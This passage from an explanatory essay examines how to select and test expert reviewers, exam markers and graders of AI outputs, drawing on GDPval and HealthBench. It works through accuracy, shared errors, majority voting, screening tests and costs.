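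EASE concludes that editors should track the quality of reviews and send manuscripts to the best reviewers. That works only if people who have reviewed well continue to do so. In a letter responding to Callaham and Tercier, García-Doval, a doctor in Spain, wrote that he could find no clear evidence of this in their paper and asked them to check their data.

### Novices chosen by a sample review

Another way to choose reviewers is to judge a sample review from each candidate. By 2006, Queensland's exam authority was recruiting markers for one of its tests through trial tasks, without requiring them to know the subject. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar approach at ICML, a large machine learning conference that needed more reviewers.

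They recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities. Few had enough publications or reviewing experience to qualify in the usual way. The experiment had three stages:

1. **Sample review.** Each of 187 candidates received one of 19 unpublished papers, and 134 returned a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert judged the reviews, and 52 people whose reviews impressed everyone who read them joined the conference.
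2. **Mentoring.** The 52 could put questions to a senior researcher, and received examples of good practice and extra reminders. The mentors also asked them to fix common faults in their first drafts, such as commenting on the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as overseeing 20 submissions, the usual load of a senior reviewer.
3. **Comparison.** Senior reviewers rated the novices' reviews and those of 3,012 ordinary reviewers from 1 to 3.

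| | Selected novices | Ordinary reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of reviews | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Completed at least one review on time | 92% | 81% |
| Took part in discussing a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Updated the review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7, a randomly chosen review by a novice would be better than one by an ordinary reviewer about 57% of the time. The novices rated their own expertise slightly lower than the ordinary reviewers did.

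This is good evidence that a conference can find competent reviewers among people its usual criteria would exclude, but it doesn't show that the sample review explains why the novices did well. They also had mentors and had volunteered for a selection process that more than a quarter of candidates didn't finish. People who complete an unpaid trial review are likely to be conscientious, whatever their skill. To isolate the value of the sample review, Stelmakh and colleagues would have needed to admit and mentor a random group of candidates as well.

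The novices may also have been overrated because their reviews were two-thirds longer, and a senior reviewer could take length as a sign of care. At an earlier conference, NeurIPS 2016, organisers asked authors to supply reviewers, most of whom were doctoral students. These reviewers gave scores similar to those from reviewers the organisers had picked, and agreed with other reviewers about as much, but the analysis didn't measure the quality of the reviews.

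### Standards that don't depend on another expert

Most of these studies measure "accuracy" or "quality" by agreement with a more senior expert. In Royal-Dawson and Baird's study, the chief marker's marks were correct by definition, because the exam recognised no higher authority. Experienced markers might agree with him partly because they had learned the same habits. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* covers a report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which also defines the "correct" grade as the one based on senior examiners' marks.

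One AQA analysis estimates each marker's reliability from how closely the scores of 17 markers rise and fall together, without treating any one person's marks as correct. On a six-mark question, the five senior examiners averaged 0.78 and the 12 ordinary markers 0.57. On a ten-mark question, the averages were 0.60 and 0.51. Senior examiners therefore seem more reliable, although markers who agree could all be making the same mistake. But the senior examiner with the highest reliability on the first question (0.91) had the lowest of all 17 markers on the second (0.34). If a board let this person set the marks for every seed script, it would be checking other markers against a poor standard on the second question, despite the good one on the first.

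The simple biology questions largely avoid the problem because the mark scheme specifies the word or number that earns the mark. Researchers can test journal reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer finds. Callaham and Tercier say that their journal's reviewers detected planted flaws about as well as reviewers at two other journals, but they didn't use such a test to measure the effect of experience. ASAPbio describes a randomised trial at the *BMJ* that compared two kinds of training with none, measuring how many errors reviewers detected and the quality of their reviews.

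Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch would show whether experienced reviewers are better at finding mistakes, even if editors prefer the way younger reviewers write. It wouldn't show whether they can recognise an important result, which is also part of a reviewer's job but can't be checked against a known answer when the paper arrives.

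## Experts who grade AI outputs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce open-ended work such as legal memos and medical advice. A program can't grade this work the way it checks multiple-choice answers, so developers hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to do it. Developers choose these graders mostly by their credentials and experience.

### GDPval

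*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested AI models on professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on what they had done in their jobs and supplied their own finished work for comparison.

Applicants to contribute tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management experience. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those chosen averaged 14 years of experience, and their past employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the BBC. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the graders only as additional experts in each occupation, so it isn't clear whether the graders met the same requirements.

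For 220 of the tasks, graders read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. But graders could sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the model Grok's work occasionally included its name.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time on average. A language model used as an automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures include half credit for cases where one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so 70.8% reflects less agreement than it seems to.

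Agreement can be converted into accuracy with some strong assumptions. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, ties are rare, and graders make their mistakes independently. Two graders who are each right with probability p then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 70.8% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The automated grader's agreement rate is five points lower, which implies that it is right about 74% of the time, eight points less than the experts. The experts could be less accurate than this if they share some mistakes, such as overrating attractive slides.

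Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the graders are no worse.

### Screening graders and testing them

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with very different backgrounds. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), the "domain experts" who sorted a model's medical answers into types of failure were two graduate students in clinical medicine. In *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people helped build and check a writing test for models. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 contractors graded search results. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten professional annotators labeled text and images. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan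 and colleagues, 2025), six paid physicians graded answers to patients' questions.

| Study | Background required or reported | Check on the person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Four years in the occupation, strong résumé, interview, background check | Quiz after training |
| Bologna and colleagues | Medical credentials and recent freelance jobs | Two pilot rounds, in which physicians explained large disagreements |
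| Schmidt and colleagues | Bachelor's degree in the subject | Attention checks and agreement with other graders |
| Ke and colleagues | Bachelor's degree and two years of annotation work | Practice round on about 50 items per task |
| Feng and colleagues | Bachelor's degree or higher, with 23 of the 36 still studying | The five who agreed most with the others re-checked the work |

Most of these checks measure attention, reasoning or agreement with colleagues. None clearly tests graders against answers established independently of them, though the GDPval quiz may have included some such answers. Choosing graders by agreement could exclude someone like Clark, the dermatologist who was right when her colleagues were wrong.

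OpenAI's researchers read the GDPval tasks, found the professionals who consistently wrote good ones, and promoted them to review other people's tasks. Choosing reviewers this way is closer to using a work sample than interviewing them is, although writing a good task and judging someone else's are different skills.

Readers often can't tell how well the chosen experts did. Bologna and colleagues found that only 4 of 14 studies with expert annotators reported how often the experts agreed. For the other ten, readers have little besides credentials to judge the experts by.

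### HealthBench

OpenAI also runs HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and the language model GPT-4.1 usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check those decisions, OpenAI had physicians make some of the same judgments.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time. Two graders choosing "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed only about a third less often than expected by chance.

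This much disagreement isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

The physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench judgments, which means a fairly lenient physician would pass about 82% of answers and a fairly strict one about 69%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the overall disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

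But these figures describe leniency, and equally lenient physicians may not be equally accurate. Two physicians could each pass 77% of answers and disagree about which ones deserved it. The physician's overall leniency and the criterion left about 82% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is disagreement about particular cases and some is physicians' inconsistency with themselves, but the analysis couldn't separate the two.

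Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, because the public data identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

How OpenAI presented a case mattered more. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to about 39%. Questions without a settled medical answer caused no extra disagreement. Physicians may be filling in the missing details differently, in which case a fuller description of the patient would help more than a more senior grader.

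Models can apply these rubrics about as well as a typical physician. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. Physicians wrote the criteria, so this result doesn't show that a model could decide what a good answer should contain.

Some later researchers have stopped using human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes an evaluation that reuses the GDPval tasks but has a Google model compare each piece of work with the professional's. In a check, three models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The GDPval experts agreed with one another slightly less often, but under a different scoring rule. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

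### The same people on different tasks

Graders' credentials don't fully determine how well they agree, because the same people can agree much more on one task than on another. In a study by Ke and colleagues, the same ten annotators labelled seven sets of 1,500 items, with five of them judging each item. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.84 when sorting billing queries into 31 categories, but only 0.39 when deciding whether a text raised a privacy concern about a disease.

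Bologna and colleagues found that agreement among experts also depends on how much text they grade at a time. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience with patients graded 300 answers, some written by doctors and some by language models, to 100 real questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 when they rated whole answers for correctness and 0.88 to 0.90 when they rated one sentence at a time.

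Graders agreed less about relevance when they rated each sentence (around 0.3) than when they rated whole answers (0.71). A single sentence often doesn't show whether an answer addresses the patient's question. Rating every sentence also took almost eight minutes per answer instead of four, but rating only three sentences gave similar results for about half the effort.

The correctness figures may make the physicians' judgment look better than it is. The measure assumes that a guesser would use every category equally often. If nearly all the sentences were correct, physicians who marked everything as correct would also agree almost perfectly.

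Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked at which texts divide experts. Thirteen language models labelled political texts by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The researchers then recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science, two for one set of texts and three for another. The specialists labelled the ten texts in their set with the most agreement among the models and the ten with the least.

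The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first kind of text but, despite knowing the subject, only 60% of the time on the harder second kind, where coin flips would give 50%. Three doctoral students who didn't specialize in these topics agreed with the specialists almost as often, at 90% and 56%.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 40 texts, and the texts were speeches and documents, not AI outputs. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator could inexpensively find items that need more than one expert by running several models as graders and sending the items on which the models disagree to a panel.

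Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one of the tasks and randomly assigned online workers to the old or new version. The chance that two workers would disagree about a text was 42% with the old instructions and 29% with the new ones. HealthBench and exam boards could also improve their rubrics before looking for better graders.

### Degrees, seniority and error rates

No study published so far in 2026 appears to relate graders' years of work or degrees to their error rate on AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from similar tasks or uses agreement in place of accuracy.

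Nakamura and colleagues also asked 165 online workers about their education, political knowledge and news habits. Workers with a degree agreed with the three doctoral students about 5 percentage points more often than workers without one. After adjusting for differences in task difficulty, the advantage shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly 5 points worse to 11 points better, so a useful benefit from education is still possible.

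Two other studies favour seniority. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled expressions of opinion more accurately than linguists in training did, and about as well as a senior researcher, which implies that the senior researcher was also more accurate than the trainees. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an expert produced better labels than students and online workers, most of whom had little or no experience of such work. But each comparison included only one senior person, so the results could reflect that person's talent rather than their experience.

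### Spotting text written by a model

Frequent use of ChatGPT for writing did predict accuracy in a study of whether people can recognise machine-written text. This task has a gold standard because the researchers know where each text came from. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of those articles.

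Five people judged whether each article in the first batch was written by a human or a machine. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing. They detected 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The fifth person edited machine-written text every day and was almost perfect.

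Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all of them did well. On the first batch, the five frequent users detected 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. They then judged four more batches, some of which used newer models or instructions meant to make the text sound human. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

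But the five differed widely from one another. The table shows the share of machine-written articles each person detected in four of the batches.

| Person | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

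In the last batch, the only article the third person called machine-written was by a human. Russell and colleagues explain that this person relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. An employer who had tested the five people on the first batch would have had no reason to expect this. A test of this skill may go out of date when a new model appears, and all the models in the study date from 2024.

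Frequent users got no feedback during the study, but they had gotten plenty from using models before. Someone who asks a model for a draft knows that the model wrote it, which makes regular use a kind learning environment for recognizing machine text. The frequent users may also have been better writers or more careful readers, and a study of nine people can't rule that out.

The result doesn't show that heavy users would grade answers well, because recognising a model's style and noticing that it has given the wrong drug dose require different knowledge. This is what one would expect if most expertise is fractionated.

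### Answer keys written by experts

Evaluators can avoid graders by asking questions with definite answers, but then they rely on whoever wrote the answers. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

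Humanity's Last Exam is a similar test covering many subjects. Its contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers checked a similar set of questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers.

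These figures probably overstate how often experts make mistakes, because the exam kept only questions that leading models had failed. A model that answers a question correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. If experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones, the exam keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% of those submitted to 21% of those on the exam.

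A perfect model would score 79% on the exam because 21% of the answer key is wrong. An evaluator who used these questions to test human graders would also mark the best candidates down for correct answers.

Professional writing isn't always the best standard. Feng and colleagues used texts by professional writers as model answers, but compared them blind with the output of three language models. In 10.5% of cases a model did better, so they replaced the professional's text.

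### What graders can learn from grading

A professional who has graded AI outputs for a year may not have become any better at it. Graders usually move on to the next answer without learning whether the advice they approved was bad, whereas a doctor who gives bad advice may see the patient again. When graders do hear about a mistake, it is often because they disagreed with colleagues, which teaches them to match the group whether or not it is right.

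Patwardhan and colleagues took work by the model GPT-5 that one of OpenAI's experts had judged worse than a professional's and showed it to another expert. In 23% of ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better. The first experts could have learned from these second opinions, but the feedback would be more useful if someone also established which expert was right.

Serious errors are hard to learn from because they are rare, and passport officers have the same difficulty with impostors. The second group of experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about 2% of its work both lost and was rated catastrophic. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work. At that rate, a grader would see one catastrophic error in roughly 100 hours, and might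 not recognise it.

Experts who grade AI outputs also lose some of the cues they normally use. A junior colleague who doesn't understand a problem may write vaguely or make careless mistakes, and a manager can learn to treat these as warnings. But a language model can write fluently even when it is wrong. In a study by Russell and colleagues, people who rarely used models for writing carried over a misleading cue. They expected humans to write more grammatically than models, but the human articles contained more grammatical errors.

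Presentation can influence experts' grades too. GPT-5 won about 5 percentage points more of its comparisons when OpenAI told it to check its work carefully, mainly for formatting faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, partly because experts liked its layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Clients also care about layout, so the graders weren't necessarily wrong, but an overall preference is a poor measure of whether the facts and calculations are correct.

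### What credentials contribute

Almost everyone in HealthBench's data was a physician, and because of this range restriction the data cannot show how well people without medical training would have graded the same answers.

Readers need specialist knowledge to spot some errors. A general reader can see that an answer is rude or incomplete, but probably won't notice that it recommends two drugs that are dangerous together or cites a law that no longer applies. Looking things up helps only if the reader suspects a problem.

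Research on automated grading supports paying for experts' knowledge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared automated graders with humans on four tests that experts had already marked. In several cases, a language model with a single rubric came at least as close to the experts' marks as non-expert humans did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. If that holds more widely, evaluators can replace non-expert graders more easily than experts. But Dev and colleagues treated the experts' marks as correct, so their comparison can't show how often the experts were wrong.

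Credentials also provide accountability and grounds for trust that accuracy alone can't. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who approves dangerous advice, and a court can ask a lawyer to explain why a document seemed sound. Patients may reasonably trust a medical chatbot more if physicians, rather than anonymous contractors, have checked it. For these reasons, a hospital could require its graders to be licensed, then choose among the licensed applicants by how accurately they grade.

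## Testing candidate graders and deciding how many to use

A hospital that wants to choose graders by accuracy has to test them, because a licence doesn't show which of two doctors is better at spotting a bad answer. Designing the test is fairly simple, but finding answers for which the hospital already knows the correct verdict is harder, as is allowing for luck in a test short enough to be affordable.

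### A screening procedure

Suppose the hospital needs doctors to decide whether a chatbot's answers to patients are safe to send. It could choose them in five steps:

1. Require the lowest credential that gives people the necessary knowledge. Here that is a medical licence, with no minimum number of years.
2. Give each applicant a work sample of 40 real chatbot answers with settled verdicts, about half of them unsafe. Count missed errors and false alarms separately.
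3. Show about ten of the answers again later in the test. Applicants who often reverse their own verdicts can't be very accurate. If they give scores instead of verdicts, the hospital can also calculate the CWS index.
4. Ask for a sentence or two of reasons with each verdict. With only two possible verdicts, an applicant may guess correctly, or may reject a dangerous answer because of its spelling.
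5. After hiring, hide seeded items among the ordinary work, as exam boards do.

Some projects select graders by credentials alone. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) required its 30 specialists to meet two of three conditions on doctorates or publications, first-authored papers at leading venues, and reviewing. *SIQA* (2026) chose 17 people by credentials but also required them to pass a calibration test on 30 images. A knowledge test can also replace credentials. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), people had to answer seven of ten questions about a scientific paper's background correctly before they could grade a video about the paper. Passing showed that they knew the subject, but not that they could judge a video.

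The hospital could also include a few answers that nobody can judge without more information. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading comprehension project, put two deliberately ambiguous questions in its ten-question entry test, and candidates had to recognise at least one as ambiguous. Such items would suit medical grading because the HealthBench physicians disagreed much more often when a question lacked context.

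There is some evidence for continuing to test people after hiring them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained label quality better than doing either alone. Warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. Workers got feedback on the test items, so the tests may have trained them as well as kept them careful.

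Seeded items reveal a decline in a grader's accuracy slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 75%, with only a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a steady grader, the hospital needs about 90 seeds, or 1,800 answers if one in twenty is a seed. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used hidden checks for 5–10% of questions and rejected any submission that failed them. That catches careless workers quickly, but a careful grader whose accuracy has slipped slightly will usually pass.

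### Where settled verdicts come from

The hospital can get settled verdicts in four ways, each with a weakness.

- **Later outcomes.** If a patient followed the chatbot's advice and came to harm, the hospital may be able to show that the advice was wrong. This is slow, and nobody learns what would have happened to patients who ignored the advice.
- **Formal checks.** A pharmacist can recalculate a dose, and a programmer can run a piece of code. These checks are reliable but cover only part of what makes an answer good.
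- **Planted errors.** Someone takes a sound answer and changes one fact, such as a dose. The hospital then knows of at least one error, but it may be easier to spot than the errors chatbots really make.
- **Long adjudication.** Several specialists study an answer with reference books and as much time as they need, then settle their differences. This works for almost any answer, but the result is still an opinion.

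Ordinary grading by trained people is not reliable enough to serve as the answer key for testing candidate graders. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases each wrote their own rubrics, and their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%. If any one of them had supplied the answer key, a candidate's result on that case would have depended mostly on which of them it was.

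*Thomson* (2026) recommends a workflow for producing expert verdicts. The researchers first check the guidelines for gaps, then the experts judge independently, and finally they discuss and reconcile only selected cases. Independent judgment stops one confident person from persuading the others before they have formed a view. But if the experts discuss only the cases they disagreed on, they won't discuss mistakes they all made.

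A mistake like that can reverse the results of a test. Suppose the panel's answer key is wrong on 6 of 40 items and the pass mark is 32. One applicant is right 85% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the panel's. She matches the key on 29.8 items on average, which is below the pass mark. Another applicant trained with the panel and shares all six of its errors. He makes four more, so he is right on only 30 items, or 75%, but he matches the key on 36 and passes.

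The damage can grow if a system keeps adjusting people's influence by how often they agree with the majority. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a rule that raises an annotator's voting weight after each agreement with the weighted majority and lowers it after each disagreement. If Clark, the dermatologist who was right about the pale cancer, started with a weight of 1 and lost 0.1 each time her three mistaken colleagues outvoted her, her weight would reach zero after ten such cases.

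Applicants' written reasons offer some protection against errors in the answer key. If several applicants reject the same verdict and cite the same drug guideline, the hospital should check the key before failing them.

### Luck in a short test

Even with a perfect key, a test of 40 items lets many weaker graders through. The chance that someone who is right with probability p gets at least 32 of them right is

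Σ C(40, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 32 to 40

A grader who is right 85% of the time has about an 86% chance of passing the test, and one who is right 75% of the time has about a 30% chance. If one in five applicants is the better kind, then out of 100 applicants, about 17 of the 20 better graders pass, and so do 24 of the other 80. Only about 42% of those who pass are therefore the better graders.

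| Rule for passing | Better graders who pass | Weaker graders who pass | Better graders' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 53% | 28% |
| 32 of 40 | 86% | 30% | 42% |
| 35 of 40 | 43% | 4% | 71% |
| 32 of 40, then 32 of 40 on a fresh test | 75% | 9% | 68% |

A second test raises the better graders' share to about 68%. Raising the pass mark to 35 increases it slightly more, but turns away over half of the better graders. The second test has to use new items, because someone who happened to know the answers to the first set would know them again.

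A ten-item test can catch people who are guessing, but it can't do much more than that. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, used ten-item entry tests with a pass mark of 8 for its student and PhD graders. All three PhD graders passed the version that asked them to confirm or reject a risk category. The paper calls this consistent with their expertise, but three people who were each right 75% of the time would have about a 15% chance of all passing such a test. On a simplified version, 24 of 33 online workers passed.

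Ranking individuals takes far more items. The hospital would need about 250 items from each grader to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a grader who is 85% accurate is better than one who is 75% accurate. At the GDPval experts' pace of 109 minutes per piece of work, that would take each grader more than eleven 40-hour weeks.

### What the top score is worth

The person with the highest score probably had good luck as well as skill, so the hospital should expect her to do somewhat worse in the job. A better estimate of her accuracy moves her score towards the average:

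estimate = average + R × (score − average)

R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between applicants. Suppose applicants' true accuracy averages 77%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 40-item test, luck adds a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so R is 5² / (5² + 6.6²), or about 0.36. An applicant who gets 38 of 40 right scores 95%, but the best estimate of her true accuracy is about 84%. With 250 items, R would be 0.78, and the best estimate for an applicant who scores 95% would be 91%.

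The same correction shrinks the gaps between applicants. Someone with 34 correct answers scored 10 points lower than the person with 38, but their true accuracy probably differs by less than 4 points. That is little reason to pay the top scorer much more.

### One strong grader or several moderate ones

The hospital could instead have several graders judge each answer and take the majority verdict. If three graders are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

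p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three graders are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. That is about as accurate as one 85% grader, at three times the cost. Adding more independent graders raises accuracy further, but graders often share errors. Suppose all three are wrong about the same 15% of answers, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated textbook. To be right 75% of the time overall, each must grade about 88% of the remaining answers correctly. If their other errors are independent, the majority grades 96% of those answers correctly, or 82% of all answers.

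| Number of 75% graders | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if all are wrong on the same 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85% |

With the shared error, graders cannot exceed 85%, however many are hired. Hiring people with different training may help more than hiring more people with the same training.

The hospital can get the same majority verdict with fewer judgments by having two graders judge every answer and a third judge only the answers they disagree on. Two independent graders who are each 75% accurate agree 62.5% of the time, so this takes an average of about 2.4 judgments per answer instead of 3.

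Adding weak graders to a strong one can lower accuracy. If errors are independent, a majority vote of one grader with 85% accuracy and two with 75% is right 88% of the time. Replacing the two 75% graders with 65% graders reduces this to 81%, which is worse than the strong grader alone. If graders are also equally good at recognising safe and unsafe answers, the best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the grader's accuracy. This gives the 85% grader a weight of 1.73, a 75% grader 1.10 and a 65% grader 0.62. Weighting therefore changes nothing with two 75% graders, who can still outvote the strong one together, but it lets the strong grader overrule two 65% graders.

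Theory and simulations support giving equal votes to people of similar skill. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) proves that a simple majority does as well on average as the best possible rule under certain conditions, including that graders' reliability varies only slightly. In simulations with independent errors, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that weighting votes helped little when all the judges were strong but gave meaningful gains when their quality was uneven, although weighting can't correct an error that everyone shares.

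Averaging grades from several people makes scores more reliable. Among the search-result graders whom Schmidt and colleagues hired, two people's grades for the same documents correlated at 0.57. The average grades of two panels of three would correlate at about 0.80. Accuracy may improve less than reliability.

### Results of screening and weighting

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024), which reanalysed data from a phone app on which 315 people sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. About two-thirds had no dermatology experience. Three-quarters of the pictures were training items, and participants saw the right answer after judging each one. The rest were test items without feedback, and participants couldn't tell in advance which were which.

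Between 21 and 25 people judged each test picture. The researchers compared random voters with those who had the best training scores among the people who judged that picture:

| Votes counted for each picture | Accuracy | Average accuracy across the seven types |
|---|---|---|
| One person at random | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Eight people at random | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Everyone | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Person with the best training score | 78.0% | 69.0% |
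| Best seven | 80.3% | Not given |
| Best eleven | Not given | 79.6% |

Choosing one person by tested performance raised accuracy by 21 points, nearly to the level of the whole crowd. In an earlier study, dermatologists averaged 74.7%. But 60% of the test pictures showed ordinary moles, so answering "mole" every time would score 60% in the first column and 14% in the second. The best individuals were much worse than the crowd on rare types, which may be the ones that matter most.

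Counting only the best seven was about 2 points better than counting everyone. Even that difference may slightly overstate the benefit of selection, because the researchers used the test results to identify seven as the best number. Hasan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the same data in which weighting votes by training accuracy improved the results.

People who judged more pictures were more accurate on the test items (r = 0.39, using the logarithm of the number judged). The extra feedback they received may have helped, but people who did well also had more reason to continue, since the app paid daily prizes. Judging more pictures did not guarantee higher accuracy. The busiest participant judged more than 10,000 pictures and answered about 60% of the test items correctly, compared with 70% for the second busiest.

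Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) had a less encouraging result in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge summaries of documents. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, yet 62 failed a simple check of whether they were reading the instructions. Only 26 passed the full entry test, which compared their ratings with the researchers' own, and 12 of those finished a longer trial.

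On a later task, the selected workers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who hadn't gone through the screening. But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' ratings correlated with experts' at only 0.03, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The screening clearly found people who agreed with one another, but it is unknown whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a check of correctness.

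Removing a few poor graders may barely change the results of a large project. *Auto-Features* (2026) measured how well 44 annotators of car adverts agreed with a language model. The researchers had planned to remove annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and their colleagues, but nobody met both conditions, so they removed the two who agreed least with the model. A manual review confirmed that both had misread the task. Agreement between humans and the model rose only from 0.687 to 0.693, because the two had supplied 30 of the 5,440 records. Schmidt and colleagues excluded one grader, and including that person's 14 reviews would have changed their main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

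Good screening may reduce the number of graders a project needs. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, tested its annotators before the main work and reports that this selection allowed it to use two graders per item. Given how majority votes work, this is plausible only if the selected graders are more accurate, not just more similar to each other.

### Costs

Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, or about $43 each. They kept the cost low by paying $1 for the entry test, which they list as about $2 an hour. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) paid the 230 people who took its entry test an average of £9.58 an hour, whether or not they passed. It invited 50 to continue, and 45 accepted. *QuALITY* paid $5 for taking its test and another $5 for passing.

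Experts cost more. Schmidt and colleagues paid them $35 an hour, so a 40-item test at five minutes per answer would cost about $117 per applicant. Testing 100 applicants and retesting the 41 who pass would cost about $16,500 and leave 22 graders, about 15 of them the better kind.

The answer key may cost more than the applicants' time. In *LMR-BENCH*, three experts examined each paper, and annotating a paper took about five hours. If three experts were also paid $35 an hour and each spent five hours on every verdict, two sets of 40 verdicts would cost $42,000. Planted errors and formal checks are much cheaper, so the hospital might reserve long adjudication for answers that can't be settled any other way.

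Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how much grading there is. An applicant who passed both tests would be right about 82% of the time on average, compared with 77% for a random applicant. A majority vote of three random applicants would be right 87% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 83% if they were all wrong about the same 15% of answers. In the second case, one screened grader does nearly as well as three unscreened ones and saves almost $6 per answer. The hospital would recover the $58,500 it spent on screening after about 10,000 answers.

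### Cheating and leaked items

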